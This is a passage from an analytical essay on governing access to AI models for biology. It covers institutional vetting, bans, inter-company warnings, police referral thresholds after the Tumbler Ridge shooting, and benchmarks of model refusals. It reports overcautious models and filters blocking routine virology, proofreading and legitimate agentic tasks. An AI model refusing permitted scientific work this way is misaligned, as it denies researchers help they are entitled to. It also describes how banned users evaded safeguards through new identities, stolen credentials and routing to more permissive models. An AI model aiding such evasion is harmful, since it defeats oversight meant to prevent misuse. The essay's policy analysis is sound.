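In February 2026, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, proposed a scheme modeled on the rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A bank has to establish who its customers are and then watch their transactions for anything that does not fit. The scheme is for AI tools that design proteins and predict their structures, because nobody can reliably predict whether a new design is harmful. It has three tiers:

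1. **The institution vouches.** A researcher applies through a university, hospital, company or other research institution, which confirms their role and approves the proposed use. The company that runs the tool decides which institutions it trusts and rejects anyone on a government sanctions list or with a conviction for a biological weapons offense.
2. **Software checks the designs.** It compares them with known pathogens and harmful functions. If a design looks dangerous and the researcher's stated purpose does not explain it, the company can freeze the design while a person reviews it.
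3. **The company watches for patterns.** Repeated flags or unexpected behavior can add up to a review, but a person must make any decision to suspend someone.

A researcher's stated purpose helps a reviewer choose between the tiers. A researcher developing a flu vaccine may produce sequences that resemble parts of a flu virus, and the reviewer would let the work continue. If the same sequences came from a researcher who claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, the reviewer would want to know why.

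The level of trust required of an institution would depend on the tool. A small protein model might be available to most institutions, while a tool that designs whole genomes might be available only to those with a strong record of oversight. Evidence of an institution's trustworthiness includes a biosafety committee and past compliance. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff, which would give it a reason to check people properly before vouching for them.

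A biosafety certificate under Wybitul's scheme would give the virologist access to a whole category of content. Feldman and colleagues would also tie her access to a declared project, much as a DNA supplier approves a particular sequence for a particular customer, which would give a monitor more information for judging her requests. But their second tier would be hard to use with a general chatbot, because no database exists for checking a plan for an animal experiment. The first and third tiers would transfer more easily.

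Companies could adopt the scheme immediately without a new law, as its designers emphasize. But if only one AI company demanded a university's endorsement, its customers could go to a competitor. A bank customer who dislikes the questions will face the same ones at the next bank, because the law requires banks to check their customers.

### Who gets in wrongly, and who is left out

Vetting works only if the person who was vetted is the one using the account. Anthropic reports that services reselling access to Claude often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. A vetted laboratory's credentials would be worth more to such a service than an ordinary customer's. OpenAI's rule about reporting misuse within 24 hours helps only after the customer notices the misuse. Comparing the account's requests with the declared project might reveal the theft sooner, for example if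 requests from a laboratory that studies mitochondria shifted to an unrelated subject.

Insiders are harder to detect because they have real credentials and projects. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. He died before trial, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed every institutional check described here. Feldman and colleagues concede that a patient insider could use a tool for legitimate work while gradually learning something harmful, and that a determined government could set up a front institution. They expect their scheme to be most useful against people acting alone.

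The same checks can exclude honest scientists. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have controls such as separating the duties of people with privileged access, which a two-person company can hardly do. Wybitul notes that some countries do not issue the certificates a provider might require, and suggests that staff approve scientists there individually in the meantime.

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher, and they treat a refusal as a further sign of risk. It would be a weak sign, because a university that could lose access for all its staff has a good reason to turn away strangers, even honest ones. If institutions refused 80% of dangerous outsiders and 60% of honest ones, a refusal would raise the odds that someone was dangerous by only a third.

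A company can also vet individuals directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security specialists fewer restrictions, has three levels of access and is open to people on individual paid plans. Biology may justify stricter rules, partly because an independent researcher usually needs a laboratory to make a design useful. But many useful projects, such as tracking how a virus evolves from published sequences, need only a computer. Institutional status can matter even for ordinary access. The team plan described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* is open only to heads of research groups at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add members of their laboratories. This is convenient, but if a biology program worked the same way, the provider would never have checked most of its users.

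### Does a ban reduce the danger?

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's ban delayed the platform's operator by a few days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists who used it continued to reach Claude through customers with zero data retention. Anthropic is still banning the accounts it finds.

A ban prevents very little if the customer returns within days. Suppose a dangerous customer's project takes 90 days and they return after five. The ban removes about 6% of the model's help, whereas the earlier table assumed that a ban would prevent 60% of the harm. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the chance that the help crossed the hazard threshold would have to be at least 89%, rather than about 8%, to justify the ban.

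A ban may be most effective against honest customers, because they are less likely than malicious ones to come back under a false name. If the provider bans the virologist by mistake, she may well obey, lose her 200 hours, and tell her colleagues to use something else.

Bans can achieve more than they did against the platform, which was a business with developers and paying customers and evaded bans as part of its work. A lone researcher might give up or lose weeks. Returning after a ban also takes money and effort, and the new accounts may leave traces that connect them to the old ones.

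Some customers won't need to return because they can use another model. After the ban, the platform's developers checked that biology questions went to more permissive models rather than Claude. Milder responses can also push people away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) does not report that any of them were doing something dangerous, and most were probably just annoyed.

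Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to control because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where no provider can see what they ask or ban them. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does nothing about these models. Some alternatives may also have gained part of their ability from Claude. Anthropic says that when laboratories train their own models on Claude's answers, those models can gain dangerous abilities in biology even if few of the answers concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over.

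A ban can still be useful when the customer has alternatives. If another model gives 80% as much help, a permanent ban removes the remaining 20%, which may include the step the customer could not manage otherwise. The scientists in Anthropic's first case went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude even though the platform offered other models, presumably because they thought Claude was better for at least some of their work.

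### Warnings between companies

If companies warn each other, a banned customer has fewer places to go. Anthropic warned the other AI companies affected by the chikungunya platform, but the platform found more permissive models afterward.

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared registry of people and institutions whose access a company has revoked for misuse, which other companies could consult. This would make bans more effective, but also more harmful when they were wrong, because an innocent scientist could no longer switch to a competitor. Suppose the registry raised the share of harm that a ban prevents from 60% to 90%, and raised an honest scientist's loss from 200 hours to 1,000. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance that the help was dangerous enough, the net benefit of a ban would fall from 41.8 to about −610.

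Shared warnings can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one company tells another that it is worried about a virologist, and the second company responds by flagging her account. If the first company hears about the flag and takes it as confirmation, both will be more confident without any new evidence. A company that shares a warning should therefore state what it observed and how sure it is, so that the recipient can look for evidence of its own.

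Companies can share some information without naming a scientist. They could describe a network of fraudulent accounts or a reseller's methods, which are easier to establish than anyone's intentions. A registry of named people seems justified for proven fraud or an attempt to build a weapon, but not for a customer like the virologist, about whom the company has only partial evidence.

### Banning or watching

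A provider that bans someone usually stops learning about them. If the ban on the chikungunya platform had worked perfectly, Anthropic would have had no evidence that the research had gone beyond a grant application. Anthropic also notes that researchers sometimes reveal secrets that could help others prepare for a threat, and that early knowledge of a project gives governments time to respond.

These are good reasons to hesitate before banning a customer, but they do not justify leaving the account fully open. The provider would be giving help it suspected was dangerous in exchange for information it might never use. That information can protect people only if the provider acts on it or tells someone who can. Monitoring also becomes harder to defend the longer it continues without a decision, particularly since most of the people being watched are innocent.

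The two aims conflict less if the provider restricts the account and keeps monitoring it. The customer can still get help with routine work, while the system refuses the most dangerous questions or sends them to a weaker model. In the chikungunya case, the operator took the blocked questions elsewhere but still used Claude for editing, which revealed the research. A restriction does not stop users from taking questions elsewhere, but it may let the provider keep seeing part of the project, which a successful ban would not.

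Whether it is worth watching an account for longer before banning it depends on how much the further help would contribute. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got only limited help, so a few more weeks of observation would have added little danger and might have shown whether the experiments had begun. The orthopoxvirus customer got a complete application in an hour, so anyone watching that account could have been too late to intervene. Anthropic's regional rule required it to ban both users, regardless of what it might have learned by waiting.

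A ban is better when the provider has proof of fraud, when it cannot limit the dangerous help without closing the account, or when nobody will review the monitoring results. None of these conditions applies to the virologist yet. Her provider could send her questions about animal experiments to a weaker model, keep helping with her grant application, and offer to restore full access once her institution confirms the project.

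## When should a company tell the authorities?

A provider that restricts the virologist's account does not know what is in her freezer. The police or a government biosecurity office could find out by calling her university or visiting the laboratory. A company makes a referral when it passes information about a user to such an authority. Unlike a restriction or a ban, a referral can protect people even if the user has already moved to another model. But a company cannot take back what it has told the police. The best-documented decision about whether to make a referral concerned a school shooting in Canada, not biology.

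### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed her messages, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article on reporting law. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

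OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. Based on what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to her first account.

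OpenAI has since said in court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company cites these figures as evidence that the model behaved responsibly. But very few users can have been refused that often, so if many of the refusals came on her second account, OpenAI had plenty of chances to notice her again.

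### What changed in the test

The 2025 test required evidence of planning. Under the newer criteria, OpenAI can consider a user an imminent risk even if the user never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI developed these criteria with specialists in mental health, behavior and law enforcement, and mental health and behavior specialists now help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today, but she did not say which messages would lead to the referral. Presumably Van Rootselaar had written about violence without setting out a plan, and the lack of a plan no longer rules out a referral.

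OpenAI has broadened what counts as evidence of an attack but still requires the attack to be imminent. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is a firmer commitment than an earlier statement, quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, that the company "may" refer such cases.

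The assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who knows what happened can see the warning in those messages. A fairer test would be to give reviewers a mix of old cases, without telling them which users later hurt someone, and count how many they would refer. If they referred Van Rootselaar along with half the users who wrote violent fiction, the new criteria would not be much of an improvement.

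O'Leary dates the work with outside specialists to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the attack. If it did, reviewing accounts it had already banned for violence might have led it to refer this one to the police in time. Any company that changes its referral test should apply the new version to its old cases, at least the recent ones.

### The users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

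In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that since the previous summer, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the cases to the authorities, and was not legally required to. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

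This account is hard to reconcile with Teran's description of OpenAI's 2025 safeguards as immediately blocking direct help with weapons. Both could be accurate if the filters missed some requests, or if most of the guides were for ordinary poisons, which a filter designed to prevent mass deaths might let through. Whether the guides were for ordinary poisons also affects the case for a referral, because a person who wants to poison a relative needs far less help than one who wants to start an epidemic, and can act much sooner. Local police are also well able to deal with a poisoner.

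Most people who ask a chatbot for a biological weapon are probably curious, testing its limits or writing a thriller. OpenAI would have done little good by sending the police hundreds of names without sorting them first. But it could have separated the users who asked once and were refused from any who received working instructions and came back with practical follow-up questions. Suspension was a reasonable response to the first group but a poor one to the second, because those users still had the instructions and OpenAI may have been the only outsider who knew.

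Anthropic, by contrast, told the authorities about the platform in the chikungunya case, although it did not claim that anyone was planning an attack.

### Does "imminent" suit a threat that takes months?

OpenAI's reviewers read Van Rootselaar's messages about eight months before the attack. Even if they had known the date, they could hardly have called the attack imminent. The problem is worse with biological weapons, because OpenAI reasoned in 2025 that making one would take weeks or months of help. An attacker might therefore send the most revealing messages long before anyone was in immediate danger.

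If a company keeps watching a user, it has good reason to wait until a threat is imminent before telling the authorities, because a distant threat gives the user time to change their mind and the company time to gather better evidence or try something milder. But a company that bans users early and refers them only when danger is imminent will miss many of the cases it means to catch, because it no longer sees the messages that might show an attack is close.

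It would be useful for a company to estimate when the authorities will have their last good chance to intervene. Suppose a project takes 26 weeks and investigators need eight weeks to establish what is going on and stop it. The company then has to refer the user by week 18. If it waits for a test that the user meets only in week 25, the referral will come too late, however accurate the test is.

Companies could keep the word "imminent" and stretch its meaning, but governments have tried this with poor results. In a paper on drone strikes that leaked in 2013, the US Justice Department argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Critics reasonably objected that this definition hardly limited anything.

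The philosopher Michael Walzer offers a better model in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He replaces imminence with three conditions for when a country may strike first: an evident intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation where waiting greatly increases the risk. A company needs less justification to call the authorities than a country needs to start a war, so it could accept weaker evidence of each condition. Someone who asked how to spread a disease in a crowd, and then asked for help buying equipment, would meet all three even if the attack were a year away.

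Under this test, a company would not report the virologist, because she has shown no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Her experiments may still be reckless, but a biosafety committee can deal with recklessness better than the police. But the test would miss a careful attacker who never reveals any intent. It would also have missed most of the scientists at Biopreparat, who did not know the purpose of their work. A company that relied only on messages could not catch such people without also reporting many honest virologists.

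### What the law allows and requires

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store other people's messages, and it generally forbids them to disclose the contents. An exception lets a company disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". As Van Dort points out, the exception allows a report but does not require one, and Canada's privacy law is similar.

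The exception does not contain the word "imminent". An earlier version required "immediate danger", but Congress removed "immediate" in 2002. A slow threat could therefore qualify if waiting would make it harder to stop. A company that thought there was a 4% chance the virologist was dangerous would find it harder to claim it believed there was an emergency.

It is also unclear whether the act covers chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited the act as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applied to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about sealing documents, so it does not settle the question for referrals. If other courts go further and hold that the act does not apply, companies will be freer to disclose conversations, subject to other privacy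 laws and their own promises to users. But they will lose the act's protection against lawsuits over good-faith disclosures under the emergency exception.

Several laws do impose a duty to report, though none clearly covers a customer like the virologist:

- **Child exploitation.** American companies must report such material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it. The largest face fines of up to $850,000, which rise with repeated violations, but no company has to search for the material.
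- **Threats to life in the European Union.** The Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' information to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It does not require the threat to be imminent. Whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted information is less clear.
- **Failures of AI models.** Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents by what goes wrong with a model or by harm that has already occurred, so a suspicious customer would not count.
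- **DNA orders.** Once the new American policy is fully in force, a certified supplier will have to report the virologist's order if it is flagged, even though nobody has to report her conversations about the same experiment.

Canada is considering Bill C-34, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and establish protocols for intervening in crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a protocol might mean calling the police or showing the user a helpline, so the bill's effect on reporting to the authorities depends largely on the details.

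Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement of the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. On November 19, experts were still urging Parliament to pass the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

### The lawsuits over failure to warn

Courts may create a duty to report before legislatures do. By September 2026, victims and their families had brought 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, as Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports. British Columbia also sued that month, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

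OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a less redacted version of its argument, made public on December 7, OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It makes a similar defense in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and also argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

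The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. People in the United States usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. If a therapist concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person, the therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

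OpenAI can argue that it is not anyone's therapist and that most of its users never speak to its staff. The plaintiffs can reply that about a dozen employees did read these messages, and that many people now confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. The second reply would extend the duty further, to conversations no employee had seen. But if the duty arose only when employees read messages, a company could reduce its liability by reading fewer of them.

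### The standard for banks

American banks work under a lower threshold. They must file a suspicious activity report if they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. They usually have 30 days to file, but must also telephone the authorities about anything urgent. "Reason to suspect" is an objective standard, so a bank that ignores obvious signs cannot excuse itself by saying nobody there suspected anything.

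The law protects banks from civil suits by customers over these reports and forbids banks from telling the customer about a report. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury, rather than to the local police. The table compares this standard with the others.

| Standard | Evidence it needs | How soon the harm must be | Is reporting compulsory? |
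|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | A credible risk | Imminent | No |
| US emergency exception | A good-faith belief in an emergency | Soon enough that disclosure cannot wait | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | No limit | Yes |
| US rule for banks | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect | No limit | Yes |

Under the bank standard, OpenAI would very probably have had to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because its employees already suspected something when they debated whether to call the police.

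The virologist is a harder case because it is unclear what the company would have to suspect. The American law against biological weapons makes an exception for "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes, so a company would need a reason to think that her research was not genuine. An anonymous email address is hardly enough. A law that required companies to report anything that might be dangerous would cover most of virology. A new law would need to define what a company must suspect as carefully as how strongly it must suspect it.

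Applying the bank rule to AI companies would also give them banks' incentive to over-report. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts shows that heavy fines for missed cases can lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators can no longer pick out the important ones. Legal protection for reporting adds to this problem, since a bank risks a penalty for failing to report but faces little penalty for a groundless report. AI companies still need some protection to report honest suspicions, but a government could offer it without imposing large fines for borderline mistakes.

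### How many reports prove useful?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also did not say whether any concerned biology, so outsiders cannot tell whether its practice has changed since the Journal's article. OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these details.

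OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the complaint is fair, because an investigator needs both sides of a conversation to understand it.

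Governments also ask OpenAI for information about its users, but seldom because of an emergency. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. In the first half of 2026, 28 of the 794 government requests it received were emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These requests are no substitute for a referral, because police cannot ask for the messages of someone they have never heard of.

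In the same six months of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the national clearinghouse, about 300 times its recent rate of police referrals. The legal duty explains only part of the difference, because software can match many illegal images against known ones, whereas a person has to interpret a threat. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in 2024 that the volume of child safety reports from all companies was overwhelming American investigators, who struggled to tell which ones were urgent. Many reports also lacked information the investigators needed.

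The banks' record is also mixed. Law enforcement seldom follows up with a bank about an individual report, but the collection is valuable to investigators who can search it. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group whose members have an interest in lighter rules, the typical bank had heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. A report can be useful without a follow-up, because investigators search the whole database when they open a case. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations.

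A good report also achieves nothing if the recipient misjudges it. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, and police later found he had made the poison ricin. Years earlier, people worried about him had referred him three times to Prevent, the British program for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Officials closed the case each time, and a government review concluded they had done so too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. OpenAI's reviewers may have made a similar mistake when they looked for a plan.

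### Should companies report earlier?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the authorities can combine a company's suspicion with information the company could not have learned from the user's messages. Suppose the company thinks there is a 3.9% chance that the virologist means harm, as in the earlier example. If an investigator then finds something in her records that is 20 times as common among dangerous people as among honest ones, the probability rises to about 45%. More often, a single call to a well-known laboratory would clear her.

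Earlier reporting would also help when a user leaves. After a series of cautious answers, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. According to OpenAI, her use then fell by more than 90%. If they had been told earlier, the police could have kept watching her whichever chatbot she used.

Companies can already report on weaker evidence. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats appeared in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave the police information identifying the users, even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The comparison is imperfect because these threats had an obvious target and anyone may report a threat against themselves,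 but a schoolchild in Tumbler Ridge could not report messages they had no way to see.

The most obvious objection to a lower threshold is privacy. People tell chatbots about fantasies, grudges and illnesses that they would not mention to anyone else, and a lower threshold would expose more of these conversations to strangers. OpenAI has warned that the police might turn up to investigate people who have broken no law, and Van Dort adds that such a visit can turn violent. She proposes that companies send serious threats to a tip line, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would prevent many unnecessary visits. It would do little for privacy, since the experts would also read the messages, though a company could at first send only a summary without the user's name.

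To avoid swamping the police, a company should do its own second review before reporting users, even under a low threshold. In the earlier example, a second review of the flagged biology users left about 208, eight of them dangerous. If each report took an investigator 20 hours, the 208 would occupy two people for a year, which is reasonable for a good chance of catching eight would-be attackers. Reporting all of the roughly 10,000 flagged users would occupy about a hundred people for a year and find at most one more attacker.

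The hardest objection to answer is that people might stop confiding. The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn of dangerous patients, and estimated that the requirement raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. States differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, so the figure is uncertain, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a therapist. Still, ChatGPT urged Van Rootselaar to seek help hundreds of times, which it could not have done if she had kept her thoughts to herself. OpenAI already refers some users to the authorities, so the objection depends on how many more people would stop confiding if it referred more, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

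Scientists have less reason to confide in a chatbot, but they could easily switch to an open-weight model if they thought an ordinary question might lead to an FBI visit. So it matters a lot who receives the report. Suppose that a referral would prevent 80% of the harm, but that an honest scientist loses 500 hours to interviews, delays and lost trust when the police investigate. With the earlier invented numbers and a 10% chance that the help was dangerous enough, the referral has a net benefit of about −170, so the provider should not make it. If specialists could do the same job discreetly and the honest scientist lost only 50 hours, the net benefit would be about 264, higher than for any response in the earlier table.

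Under official US guidance, DNA suppliers should report suspicious orders to the FBI's weapons of mass destruction coordinators, who work in its field offices and deal regularly with laboratories. AI companies could report biological threats that develop slowly to the same coordinators, and make emergency calls to the local police only when a person may be about to hurt someone.

The virologist's provider does not have enough evidence for either yet. It should first ask where she works and what her committee has approved. If she named a laboratory that had never heard of her and kept asking for help with the animal experiments, the provider would have good reason to call a specialist, even if no attack was imminent and it could not prove she was planning one.

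## Who bears the cost of wrong suspicions?

Suppose the virologist works in a public health laboratory, her committee has approved the experiments, and she dislikes giving companies her name. Any restriction her provider places on her is then a mistake that harms her. Because most flagged users are honest, such mistakes will be far more common than caught attackers.

### What a false alarm costs

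The mildest harm is a blocked answer, though even that can come at a bad moment. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, includes the case of a biomedical researcher who was relying on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work through the night before a deadline in August 2026. Codex stopped with a warning about biological research, and repeated it when the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. In the same thread, a virologist in Taiwan reports that OpenAI's system blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies. Another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread, and an American doctoral student in immunology says the restrictions affect half of their work.

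Nobody has verified who these people are, and the thread cannot show how common the problem is because a complaints thread attracts people with complaints. Other evidence is consistent with their accounts, though. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that safeguards often restrict well-meant use, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". The biosecurity newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) reported in *Five Things* that in early July, before Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter, the model would not help with anything related to biology, not even interpreting a routine chemical measurement. No published survey seems to measure how many hours scientists lose.

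Closing a scientist's account does more harm, because she may lose drafts and half-finished analyses along with access to the model. Her employer can also learn of the suspicion, because under the arrangement Anthropic has announced for some business customers, flags go to the customer's own staff. She might then have to explain herself to a manager who doesn't know that most flags are false alarms.

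A report to the police can do the most damage. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, and in 2002 the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest". Louisiana State University dismissed him within weeks, after the Justice Department told it not to use him on projects the department funded. The department cleared him in 2008 and settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. Few referrals from an AI company would do this much harm, but the company cannot control what investigators do with a name it gives them.

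### Measuring both mistakes together

A useful test of a model's safeguards has to count both wrong refusals and dangerous answers. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe one that they developed at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win the reviewers' agreement over three rounds. The prompts form three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrow topics most useful for causing a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
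- Biomedical Dual-Use has 149 prompts about legitimate research that somebody could exploit. Models should refuse the general public but answer verified scientists.
- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, including basic questions about alarming subjects. Models should always answer.

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models, ten times each. If a provider's filter did not block the request, three other AI models judged whether the answer contained what the prompt had asked for. The table shows some of the results, along with later results for Beam, from November, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

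| Model | Share of the two risky sets refused | Share of the harmless set answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Beam | 64.5% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (first run) | 45.5% | about 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98% or more |

The most cautious models made the most mistakes on harmless questions, but this trade-off can change. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate on risky prompts had risen to 73.5%, yet it answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, which had produced no refusals in May. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A scientist who plans a project around what a model answers in May may find that it behaves differently by July.

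The two strictest models refused harmless questions mainly on sensitive subjects, such as biosafety. Their refusals therefore mostly affected people who study dangerous things for good reasons, and would rarely have affected a student of ordinary genetics.

We still learn little about the virologist from the harmless set, because most of her questions would belong in the dual-use set, where BioTIER counts refusing an unverified user as correct. A model with a perfect score would refuse all of those questions. This scoring makes sense if she can easily get verified, but otherwise it leaves out most of the burden the safeguard puts on her.

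LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* comes closer to her experience. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones.

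That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the writers kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the legitimate ones were full of terms like "pathogen". It still suggests that the safeguards react largely to vocabulary. For GPT-5.5, a filter outside the model refused 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%. The Taiwanese virologist had guessed that the words "virus" and "replication" caused the question to be blocked.

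The two tests' results are compatible because the tests define legitimate work differently. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, whereas LatchBio's tasks are real analyses, some of which BioTIER would probably class as dual-use. A company's claim that its model answers 98% of harmless biology questions can therefore be true even if the model blocks much of a virologist's work.

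### When does an affiliation mean something?

A reviewer who cannot judge a scientist from her messages will look at where she works, as Anthropic did when the chikungunya application named a military institute. This can be sound reasoning, but a military link is weaker evidence in a country where many honest scientists have one.

Suppose that 60% of dangerous projects have a military link, compared with 5% of legitimate virology projects worldwide. Such a link would raise the probability that the virologist in the earlier example is dangerous from 3.9% to 33%. But if she lives in a country where the armed forces run many of the hospitals and 40% of legitimate projects have a military link, the probability rises only to 5.7%. A reviewer who is already more suspicious of her because of her country, and then uses the worldwide figure, counts her country against her twice.

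Military interest in an infection is often innocent. The US Army, for example, developed an experimental chikungunya vaccine in the 1980s. Evidence about a particular institution or type of work is much more useful. The international assessments in the venom case concerned one class of toxins, so they would give a reviewer no reason to suspect a cancer researcher in the same city.

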